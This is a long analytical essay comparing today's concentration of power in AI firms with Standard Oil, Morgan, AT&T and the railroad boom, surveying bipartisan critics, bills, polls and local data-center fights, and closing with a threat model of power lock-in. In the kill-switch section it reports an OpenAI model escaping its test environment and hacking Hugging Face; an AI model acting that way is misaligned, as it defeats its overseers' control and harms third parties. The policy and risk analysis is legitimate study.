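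Rockefeller came to dominate oil refining less by refining cheaply than by using the railroads against his rivals. In the early 1870s the railroads planned to divide the oil traffic with the help of a select group of refiners, who would get a discount on their own shipments and a payment on everyone else's. If the listed rate were $1 a barrel and the discount and the payment were 40 cents each, a favored refiner would pay 60 cents to ship a barrel. Its rival would pay $1, and the railroad would give 40 cents of that to the favored refiner. Violent opposition from oil producers stopped the plan before it took effect, but in the meantime Rockefeller induced the other Cleveland refiners to sell to him. Nvidia's lead has a more ordinary explanation, which is that its customers have built their products on its chips and software.

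Standard also gave $250,000 to a fund to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. That is about $10 million at today's prices, but the economy was then only around $15 billion, and the same share of today's economy would be roughly $500 million. Musk's $474 million in the 2026 elections is close to that. The $75 million that the AI industry gave to Leading the Future's main committee is far less.

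Influence did not always protect Standard. When Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to revoke its charter, the state's Republican boss, Marcus Hanna, warned him that such a case was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson persisted and won in 1892, but Standard reorganized under New Jersey's looser corporate law and kept its monopoly. The Supreme Court ordered its breakup into 34 companies in 1911, about three decades after it had reached 90% of the market. The example counts against calling today's concentration unprecedented, but it also suggests that American institutions can be slow to correct such a problem.

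AT&T is a closer parallel in information. For much of the twentieth century it carried most Americans' telephone calls, and regulators tolerated its monopoly but controlled its rates. Just before its breakup in 1984 it had about a million employees, or more than 0.4% of the population, a larger share than Ford had in 1925 or Amazon has now. A ranking of tycoons would miss much of this because millions of people owned AT&T's shares. The Economist's *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026) lists the breakup among the times government tamed an over-powerful industry. But AT&T only carried conversations, while OpenAI's models write one side of every conversation on ChatGPT, and OpenAI can change how they write it.

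### When the government needed a banker

No AI executive has yet had power like J. P. Morgan's in the panic of 1907, when he acted as the central bank the country lacked. In June 2026, by contrast, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly to avoid another rescue like Morgan's, so the remedy then was to give the government an ability it had lacked.

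If a frontier AI model caused an emergency, officials might need help from the company that built it, which knows far more about the model than they do. They would depend on that company less than officials depended on Morgan, because a rival laboratory could also offer expertise.

Wealthy business owners have also held public office before. Andrew Mellon served as treasury secretary for more than a decade while he continued to run one of the country's largest groups of industrial companies. Musk likewise kept his companies while he led the government's efforts to cut spending, but he left within months.

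### Railroads and data centers

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, call the railroad era the closest historical analogue to the AI buildout. Dividing annual investment by GDP allows a comparison of booms across 150 years, but estimates for AI differ because they count different things. Wachter and Wachter divide the worldwide capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle by US GDP. Their total includes warehouses and foreign data centers, which don't count as AI investment in the United States, but such figures also leave out private companies, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out. Goldman's own US estimate, reported by AskFuzz, is lower.

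*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives the narrowest figure. She counts US spending on data center construction, networking equipment and any computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI, which published her estimate, cautions that the extra computer spending may include some ordinary business equipment.

The financial historian Ahamed (2026) gives both an average and a peak figure for the railroads in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects AI investment through 2032, and *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the railroads.

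| Investment | Period | Share of US GDP | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, average | 1870–1890 | 2.24% | Van Nieuwerburgh, via EconoTimes |
| Railroads, average | 1870s and 1880s | About 2.5% | Ahamed |
| Railroads, peak | Early 1870s | Nearly 5% | Ahamed |
| AI infrastructure in the US | First quarter of 2026 | About 0.8% | Juniewicz |
| AI investment in the US | 2026, forecast | 1.8% | Goldman Sachs, via AskFuzz |
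| Five companies' worldwide capital spending | 2026, forecast | 2.4% | Wachter and Wachter |
| AI buildout in the US, average | 2025–2032, projected | 3.63% | Van Nieuwerburgh |

Spending in 2026 is about equal to the railroads' average on the broadest count and a third of that average on the narrowest. It is at most half of the railroads' peak. The gap could be wider, since Advisor Perspectives (2025) cites technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's figure of 6% for the railroads.

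Van Nieuwerburgh's projection would put AI ahead of railroads, canals, electrification, highways and telecommunications. But it depends on developers completing 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, and the forecast is changing quickly. The AI figure in his March draft was 2.8%. According to EconoTimes, he has also acknowledged that he assembled the historical figures on different bases and that his railroad estimate may be too low because it omits locomotives and rolling stock.

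AI differs more clearly from the railroads in how few companies do the spending. The United States had about 350 railroad companies in 1872. If they had evenly split peak railroad spending of nearly 5% of GDP, each would have spent about 0.014% of GDP. Amazon alone plans capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, or 0.7% of GDP, about 50 times that share. The comparison exaggerates the gap because some railroads were much larger than average and not all of Amazon's money goes to American data centers. But these factors are unlikely to account for all of a fiftyfold difference, which is the best evidence for Hawley's claim about capital.

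The railroads also depended more on outsiders' money. They raised over three-quarters of their construction funds by selling bonds, so investors could stop them. Jay Cooke, the most prominent banker in the country, promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific Railroad but had raised only $14 million by the start of 1873. That September his creditors cut him off, his bank closed, and new construction soon stopped. Until recently, the largest AI firms could pay for most of their building out of profits, so they depended much less on lenders than Cooke did. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five biggest spenders' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so lenders may be regaining some of the power they had over the railroads.

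Chips wear out faster than railroad track, too. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year, so companies will have replaced most of today's hardware within four years. A railroad that owned the only line through a valley could charge for it for decades, while an AI firm has to keep buying new hardware to stay ahead. This helps the richest companies but also gives rivals regular chances to catch up.

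### An old fear of bigness

The price of refined petroleum fell from about 25 cents a gallon to under 10 cents during the 1870s, while Standard was taking over the industry. Contemporaries credited the growing output of the oil fields. Lamoreaux shows that Standard's critics were less angry about prices than about its brutal treatment of competitors and the undue influence over politics they feared its wealth would give it. Their outrage helped push Congress to pass the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890.

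The fear grew as other industries consolidated. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations, and by a conservative estimate a third of these controlled more than 70% of their markets when they formed. Americans then faced dominant companies in dozens of industries at once, a broader concentration of economic power than AI firms have produced so far.

Crane and Novak (2023), in *Democracy and the American Antimonopoly Tradition*, trace the political objection back much further. In Thomas Jefferson's time, opponents of monopoly distrusted large government as well as large business and wanted to stop the state from handing out commercial favors. Theodore Roosevelt thought giant companies were inevitable and wanted federal agencies strong enough to control them. Robert Bork, a judge and legal scholar whose ideas gained ground in the 1970s, argued that a government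 with that much power would threaten free markets and personal liberty. All three positions recur in the argument over AI. For example, someone who fears the White House's power over Anthropic is closer to Jefferson's followers than to Roosevelt.

Bork and his allies persuaded the courts to judge large companies mainly by whether they harmed consumers. By that test, the AI laboratories look fairly harmless at present, because they offer free chatbots and the cost of completing a given task has been falling. Hawley's complaint, like Warren's in 2019, belongs to an older tradition, which holds that a company can be too powerful even if its products are cheap. His reason for objecting to the concentration of power in AI firms therefore has plenty of precedent, even if the concentration itself is new.

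### Whether the combination is new

Henry Ford may be the best earlier example of someone with all three kinds of power. He was rich, used his newspaper, the Dearborn Independent, to spread antisemitism, and ran for the Senate in 1918. But he lost, and his paper gave every reader the same text, which critics could buy and answer. Standard Oil and Morgan combined capital with political influence, but neither had a comparable hold on what the public read. AT&T owned the telephone wires but didn't control what people said over them.

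Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, a search page that shows AI-written answers to a large share of Americans, and one of the larger lobbying budgets in Washington. Musk has a record fortune, a social network, a chatbot whose politics his company has deliberately changed, and a huge election budget. No company or tycoon in these earlier cases had as much capital, information and political power together, so on a literal reading Hawley has a reasonable case.

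The case that this concentration is unprecedented is weaker than it sounds, because almost any combination is unprecedented if described narrowly enough. Henry Ford, for example, was the first person to own both the world's leading car company and an antisemitic newspaper. Much of the present combination also predates the AI boom. Google and Facebook already had the money, the lobbyists and the data about their users when Elizabeth Warren attacked them in 2019. AI has mainly added conversations with users.

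So the claim depends heavily on information, where AI firms have greater reach than earlier companies did, but there is little evidence of their influence. The firms still have less political power than Morgan had. A company that could reliably turn its chatbot's audience into votes or laws would have a power Rockefeller never had, but nobody has yet shown a company doing this.

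## Where critics on the left and right agree

Even without such proof, many politicians in both parties think AI firms already make decisions that the public should make, and some say so in nearly the same words. Their bills and votes are a better test of agreement than their speeches, because a senator can denounce oligarchs without asking anyone to give anything up.

### Hawley and Bannon on the right

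Hawley wants action on jobs, data centers and children. In First Things, he proposes giving workers rights over how their companies use AI and reserving some work for people, including dispensing medication, providing personal counseling and arguing in court. He welcomes technology that helps truck drivers but opposes replacing them. He would stop AI companies from building more data centers until they agree to supply their own power and protect household electricity rates and local water. For children, he relies on the GUARD Act.

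His answer to "Who decides?" is citizens, and he distrusts experts as much as executives. A century ago, he writes, thinkers such as Herbert Croly and James Landis wanted experts to run an economy they thought too complex for ordinary people, and people in Silicon Valley now make the same case for themselves. He calls this "the administrative state, now venture-backed". His argument is in tension with his own proposal for a federal program to evaluate AI models, which would need many experts. He could reply that those experts, unlike the companies' engineers, would answer to an elected government.

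Hawley is challenging his own party, though carefully. According to The Dispatch, he gave the speech behind the essay a few hours after Trump signed the June order asking companies to voluntarily submit new models for review. His audience of about 500 included FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and senior aides to Vance and Rubio. He didn't criticize Trump, but The Dispatch read the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance's position on AI and his ties to Silicon Valley investors.

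Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, calls the technology executives around Trump "broligarchs" and said in 2025 that they were "inside the wire", a military phrase for an enemy who has got past the defenses. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in signing a letter organized by Humans First, a conservative group. The letter urged the president to require testing and government approval before companies release their most powerful AI systems.

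Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* contrasts Bannon with the Democrat Greg Casar. Casar wants Congress to limit concentrated power, while Bannon wants a president to use it against the industry. Bannon's plan would leave the AI firms as large as they are and let the executive branch decide what they may sell. The Commerce Department already exercised that kind of control in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

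### Warren, Sanders and Casar on the left

Warren's 2019 essay left out AI, but on 11 June 2026, the day after Hawley's essay appeared, she applied much the same argument to AI. In her opening statement, in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she accused technology giants of "concentrating ownership over powerful technologies" and trying to rewrite the rules that govern them. This statement is much better evidence of her view of AI firms than the quotation Brookings used.

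Much of her statement concerned debt. She said AI companies once paid for their own growth but are now borrowing more than a trillion dollars, partly from private credit funds, which lend to companies as banks do and borrow from banks. If the companies can't repay, the losses could spread from the funds to the banks and then to people who never invested in AI. She fears the government would then rescue the companies, and she noted that OpenAI had asked the Trump administration for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees. She asked the four witnesses whether they would support a bailout. Two flatly said no and two avoided a direct answer. If officials are afraid to let a company fail, it has a kind of power that market share and lobbying figures don't measure.

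She also attacked Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to testify. She listed the company's $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration, Huang's donation toward the White House ballroom and his seat on Air Force One for Trump's trip to meet President Xi. Meanwhile, the administration was relaxing the rules that kept advanced chips out of China. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that the gifts changed the policy. She had made a similar complaint in December 2025, when Huang met privately with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, she accused him of lobbying to kill the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would give American buyers priority for advanced chips.

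Sanders has put his position into a bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws requiring the government to review AI products before release and ensuring that workers benefit from the economic gains. The laws would also have to keep new data centers from raising household energy costs, harming the environment or taking public subsidies, and communities would have to approve each new data center. These conditions go far beyond Hawley's, but both men would withhold permission to build until their conditions were met.

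Casar, a Texas representative who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, focuses on prices and wages. His bill would ban companies from using automated systems and personal data to set them individually. Without the ban, an airline could charge more to a traveler whose recent searches suggest she is flying to a funeral. Casar has accused Delta Air Lines of using such technology, but Delta denies setting prices with personal data. The bill addresses the power that comes from information by limiting how companies profit from what they know about people.

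Casar also wants to abolish super PACs. He told Politico he knows "for a fact" that consultants are advising clients to avoid AI as an issue so that no AI super PAC spends millions against them. This somewhat supports the theory that the industry's money works mainly by deterrence, but Casar is campaigning against that money and named nobody who had taken the advice.

### What they agree on

All of these critics think that unelected executives are making public decisions. Hawley complains that the country is being told to leave AI to a few brilliant people in California, Warren says the companies are writing their own rules, and Bannon says they have captured the White House. The complaint fits some decisions better than others. OpenAI alone decides how ChatGPT answers a question about abortion, but a city council approved the data center in Festus, and Trump chose to make his testing program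 voluntary. In the last two cases, the critics are partly blaming companies for elected officials' choices.

They also agree that owners collect the gains while workers and towns bear the burdens. Hawley uses the letter K to describe this split, Warren refers to a "handful of the richest people," and both senators cite electricity as evidence. Hawley cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12% by 2028. Warren says household electricity prices have risen by more than 16% since Trump took office. Neither figure shows how much of that increase data centers caused, because power bills also reflect fuel costs, storm damage and old transmission lines. The evidence on jobs is even weaker. Hawley's figure of nearly one in five workers is the share who think AI or automation is likely to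 replace them, not the share it has replaced.

Critics on the left and right agree most closely that companies' voluntary promises are not enough. In *Hawley Op-Ed*, Hawley (2026) asks for "binding legal requirements, not hollow promises" on data centers. Two days later, Warren dismissed the administration's approach to power bills as "a weak request for voluntary commitments". Bannon told Axios that testing must be mandatory. They disagree mainly about Trump. Hawley writes that the president was right to ask the companies to pay their own way, and he wants to make that request law. Warren calls the administration corrupt.

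### Why their reasons differ

Hawley bases his case on a religious view of work and community. He says that work is a calling, and that the people who won the eight-hour day did so by insisting that a worker has a family, a soul and a Sabbath. Warren and Sanders argue from equality and want ordinary people to share in the wealth AI creates. Warren also makes the older antimonopoly objection to letting a few companies own what everyone depends on. Bannon calls himself an economic nationalist and wants to curb global corporations' power over American workers.

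If Congress taxed AI profits heavily and used the money to pay every American a comfortable income, that would answer much of the egalitarian complaint. But it would make Hawley angrier, because he thinks that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem and degrades him. The gap is narrower on actual policy. Warren proposes to spend an AI tax on free education, apprenticeships and new jobs, and Hawley also wants the government to commit resources to helping people adapt.

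If regulators replaced today's AI giants with a hundred small companies, antimonopoly critics would have most of what they wanted. But truck drivers would still lose their jobs if those companies sold self-driving trucks, and a hundred companies competing for teenagers' attention might build more dangerous companion chatbots than five would.

In a third hypothetical case, one company owns every frontier model but protects jobs, shares its profits and keeps children safe. That would resolve most of the specific complaints on both sides. Hawley could still say that a country governed by oligarchs isn't a republic, and an antimonopoly critic would agree with him. Both sides therefore object to concentrated power itself, but this is only one of their concerns, and their bills seldom address it.

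Hawley's historical model for spreading ownership is Abraham Lincoln's Homestead Act of 1862, which offered 160 acres of public land to any citizen willing to work it. He credits the act with preventing a new landed gentry in the West. When he applies the principle to AI, he asks the companies to pay for their own power and water but doesn't ask them to give up any property.

### The 99 to 1 vote

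The most lopsided vote on AI was in July 2025, when the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A letter from the office of Sen. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes the moratorium's opponents as a huge coalition of governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers from both parties. Their reasons included child safety, deepfakes, electricity prices and a general dislike of Washington overriding the states.

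The 99 votes to remove the moratorium overstate the agreement, since at least one came from a senator who still wanted it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after an attempt at compromise failed. He later told Axios, "I still think we'll get there". The vote was also easier to win than one imposing new requirements, because it only stopped something the industry wanted. It did preserve a check on AI firms by leaving states free to regulate them.

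Trump later took up the idea of a moratorium, and overriding state laws has since become a condition of other deals. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the government block unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also override state AI laws. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported the talks most strongly, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the result would let the industry regulate itself.

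### Bills with sponsors from both parties

Members of both parties have put their names to a series of AI bills. These are the ones most relevant to the agreement between left and right:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main concern | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Children | Approved 22–0 in Senate committee, April 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Safety | Sponsors asking for a vote, September 2026 |
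| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Jobs | Not law as of August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Safety | In House committee, August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety | In two House committees, September 2026 |
| Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act | Fallon (R), Warren (D) | Competition | Introduced, as of August 2026 |

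The GUARD Act would set criminal penalties and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and keep AI companions away from children. It would restrict what the companies may do but would not reduce their size.

Both chambers want to protect children from chatbots, but even here they disagree about how strict to be and haven't enacted a law. On 29 June the House passed a package that includes a rule that chatbots must tell minors they are talking to an AI. Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and in August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own.

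A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would also create a federal program, run by the Energy Department, to test advanced AI systems. Developers could not release such a system without taking part. The department would have to draw up options, including possible nationalization, in case AI far beyond human ability seemed likely. That comes closer to addressing ownership than most of these bills do, though nationalization would move power to the government rather than spread it. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

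The jobs bill by Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is more modest. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many jobs they had cut because of AI. This would give the public data that mostly only employers have now, though it would not slow layoffs or share profits. Hawley particularly needs such data because his argument about the K rests partly on surveys of what workers fear.

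Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their "kill switch" bill after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to use it. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records. Lieu's office notes that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June. A dedicated law would set clearer limits on such orders, but it would also add to the executive branch's power over the companies.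 Later rules would determine which systems and companies the law covers, as PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* points out.

The FRONTIER Act would create the first federal safety rules for the most capable AI models. Developers would have to publish information about their models and how they manage risks, accept independent audits, and report dangerous incidents. Larger companies would have heavier duties. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They also want uniform national standards instead of differing state ones. Roll Call reported that a safety group objected in June that the draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

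Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, defends it as covering "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hawley uses the same phrase as an accusation. For Franklin, the small number is convenient because the government can supervise those companies closely and leave start-ups alone. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Such a bill can attract both parties partly because they don't have to agree on whether so few companies should dominate the field.

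The only bill in the table that is mainly about competition, from Warren and Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, would set requirements for how the Defense Department buys cloud services, data infrastructure and AI models. The department is a large buyer, so the requirements could help smaller suppliers, but they wouldn't directly change the market for other buyers. Warner's own draft, the AI AGENT Act, goes further. It would require large platforms to let users bring in an independent AI agent of their choice, so that a platform couldn't force its own assistant on them.

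Warren has also sponsored chip export bills with Republicans, with Jim Banks of Indiana to ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China and with Tom Cotton of Arkansas to track smuggled ones. The bills go against the wishes of Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the industry, so they are a fair test of whether the two parties will act against an AI firm. But they are meant to hold back China and would not change Nvidia's share of the American market.

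In September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked their leaders to act at once. They wrote that committees had already reported "dozens of bipartisan bills" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Saxena wrote the next day in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The only law in Steptoe's list of enacted AI legislation is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which Cruz sponsored in the Senate and which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent.

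### What voters say

Polls show wide support for regulating AI, but they provide less evidence about the parties than politicians claim. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI systems.

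A high total can reveal something about each party even without a breakdown. Suppose Democrats, Republicans and independents each make up a third of a poll. If every Democrat and every independent said yes, an overall figure of 86% would still require

3 × 86 − 200 = 58% of Republicans

to say yes as well. The same sum for 74% gives only 22%. So the first poll could not have reached its total without a Republican majority, while the Quinnipiac total alone leaves open whether most Republicans agree. They may well do, since the other two groups are very unlikely to be unanimous.

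The wording matters too, because few people will tell a pollster that a dangerous machine should have no off switch, and the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. A more general Reuters poll published in October found that most voters think neither the administration nor Congress takes AI's risks seriously enough. These polls are about safety and regulation, so they don't show whether voters object to a few companies holding so much of the industry, or would feel differently if there were fifty.

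### Festus and other towns

The national argument also plays out locally, in fights over data centers. Festus, south of St. Louis, has 12,000 people according to Hawley's essay or 14,000 according to his op-ed. The $6 billion data center project there came to more than $400,000 per resident. The council meeting filled a high school gymnasium, and nearly 40 people spoke. They asked who would pay for the power and what would happen to the water and the value of their land. According to Hawley, the city could only point to the developer's promises.

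The vote against the council came a week later in one of his accounts and "a few weeks later" in the other. Voters were punishing a decision the council had already made, so the election by itself didn't stop the data center. But council members elsewhere who see their counterparts in Festus lose their seats have a strong reason to demand a written guarantee before voting for a data center.

These fights over data centers unite people who disagree about much else, which helps explain why Hawley and Sanders both take them up. By November Hawley was also seeking a national moratorium, according to Newsweek, and voters had just rejected data centers in nearly every ballot measure on them. But the residents of Festus asked about their bills, wells and land, and they would have asked a small company with a similar plan the same questions. Concentration matters to them mainly because few developers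 can invest $6 billion in one town, and a town of that size has little chance of matching the lawyers and engineers such a developer can hire.

Congress has moved faster on electricity than on AI models. The day before Saxena's article appeared, the House passed a bill that would require state utility regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. Regulators could still decide against it, while Hawley wants to require data centers to pay.

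### The case against the critics

Trump has made the bluntest case against regulation. In a Truth Social post on 14 September, he called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX" and described AI and data centers as the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that Google wanted to build in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

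By that weekend, several AI chief executives appeared to be asking for regulation, and Trump turned them down. They might have been sincerely worried, or they might have expected the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. Either way, his refusal counts against Warren's charge that his administration gives the companies basically whatever they want. The charge fits Nvidia better, since it wanted looser export rules and got them.

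Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, is milder. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and he prefers a partnership with the AI companies to a set of rules. He let the House leave in September for a six-week recess without acting on the safety bills. Companies and officials can revise an agreement faster than Congress can amend a law, which helps when a technology changes within months. But a company can also withdraw from an agreement, a weakness that Hawley and Warren both complain about.

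Cruz bases his case on competition with China. He argues that the country that wins the AI race will spread its values through the technology, and that fifty different state laws could stifle American companies before they can compete abroad. His SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for waivers from existing federal rules while they test new products. The strength of his argument depends on how much a particular regulation would slow companies down. An audit would cost little for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, while a halt to data center construction would be very expensive. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the kill switch bill, thinks controls would help companies move faster, because customers will trust AI agents with more important work if someone can stop the agents.

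The race with China can be used to argue both for and against what AI firms want. Warren uses it to argue against Nvidia's sales to China, and Banks and Cotton agree with her. But it also weakens the case against concentration. If the country needs the largest possible models soon, it needs companies that can pay for them, and people who put the race first may accept that a few firms will dominate. Hawley says he wants to lead the world in AI and also preserve American values, but he doesn't say which he would give up if he couldn't have both.

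Some Democrats also give growth a high priority. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is founding a caucus for small AI businesses with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican. Their approach could reduce concentration by helping new companies grow instead of restraining existing ones.

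### When Democrats take over in January

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and McQue reports that AI regulation will be a top priority (*Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes their plans. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, wants to protect households from the energy costs of data centers. Trahan plans bills to require independent testing of leading models and to make clear that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm. Greg Landsman of Ohio wants to combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one large bill.

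Democrats will control the House agenda right away, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep the FRONTIER Act or the kill switch bill off the floor. Committee chairs can also compel executives to testify, and Casar wants them to testify under oath. In October Lofgren and other Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers didn't intend. As members of the minority, they couldn't require the companies to answer. Lieu has privately proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.

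Hearings may matter even if no bill passes, because much of the information the public lacks is known only to the companies. Huang turned Warren down in June, but at a Senate hearing in early December he faced hostile questions and acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming majority now thinks the speed of AI development requires action.

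Passing laws will be much harder. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and he can veto whatever Congress passes. If Democrats and their allies held 52 Senate seats, for example, they would need eight Republicans to end debate on a bill and 15 to override a veto. Hawley might be one of them, but few of his Republican colleagues have gone as far as he has. He would also no longer chair the subcommittee he used to question AI companies about children, because chairs come from the majority party.

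Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks an AI law is more likely than people expect. He suggests that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills Congress must pass every year, or that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Supporters of preempting state AI laws can use annual bills too. In November 2025, Markey urged Senate Democrats to oppose the yearly defense bill if it contained a moratorium on those laws. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors took the possibility of regulation seriously and partly because they doubted the returns on AI spending.

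The Democrats' top priorities are energy costs, model testing and liability. Action on each could be expensive for AI firms, and a liability rule might make them more cautious than any promise has. Yet a company could pay its full electricity bill, pass every audit and compensate everyone it harmed while its market share kept growing. The AI agency that Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Michigan senator, has called for could in principle also address concentration. He would need Republican votes to create it, and Hawley, who agrees with more of his criticism than most Republicans do, has written that a country governed by experts "is not self-governing".

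## How concentrated power could become a catastrophe

Most AI legislation in Congress deals with particular harms, such as high electricity bills or dangerous chatbots. Some researchers worry that concentrated power could itself cause a disaster, even if the companies pay their bills and their models work as intended.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a harm as catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and as existential if humanity can never recover its full potential. It counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. A company that overcharges its customers for decades does serious economic damage but falls well short of either threshold. A ruler whom nobody could ever remove would meet the existential one even if most people lived comfortably.

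The argument that today's concentration could lead there has four steps:

1. A company or government that leads in AI gets further ahead.
2. It turns its lead into control over the state or the public.
3. The usual checks, such as elections, courts, strikes and rivals, fail to stop it.
4. The result is locked in, meaning that people outside the ruling group can no longer reverse it.

Each step needs its own evidence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues for every route to permanent loss of human control. Four steps can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all happen. If each had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. These figures are only illustrations, and more than one route could lead to the same outcome.

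### When a lead grows

A company can stay ahead for years without becoming dominant. Suppose some measure of the best model's capability triples every year, and a rival stays exactly six months behind. The rival is always where the leader was half a year ago, so its share of the leader's capability is

1 ÷ 3^0.5 ≈ 0.58.

The rival's capability stays at 58% of the leader's, even ten years from now. However fast the leader progresses, it doesn't become dominant as long as the rival copies that progress on schedule, because dominance requires the relative gap between them to widen.

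AI could widen it by helping to build better AI. Suppose such help doubles the leader's pace, so that one year brings what used to take two and capability grows ninefold. The rival's share then depends on whether it gets similar help, and how soon:

| Case | Rival's share at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Leader speeds up, rival does the same six months later | 58% | 33% | 33% |
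| Leader speeds up, rival never does | 58% | 19% | 6% |

If the rival never speeds up, it goes from six months behind the leader to fifteen months behind in two years, and the gap keeps growing. If it speeds up six months after the leader, its share falls once and then holds steady. So a feedback loop in AI research gives one company a runaway lead only if that company also keeps others from starting the same loop.

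These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend heavily on how capability is measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the social effects of very rapid AI progress, estimates that the computation used for frontier training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and improvements made after the main training add roughly another factor of three. Multiplied together, these give growth of more than 30 times a year. On that measure, a rival six months behind has 18% of the leader's capability instead of 58%, even though its model is the same in both cases.

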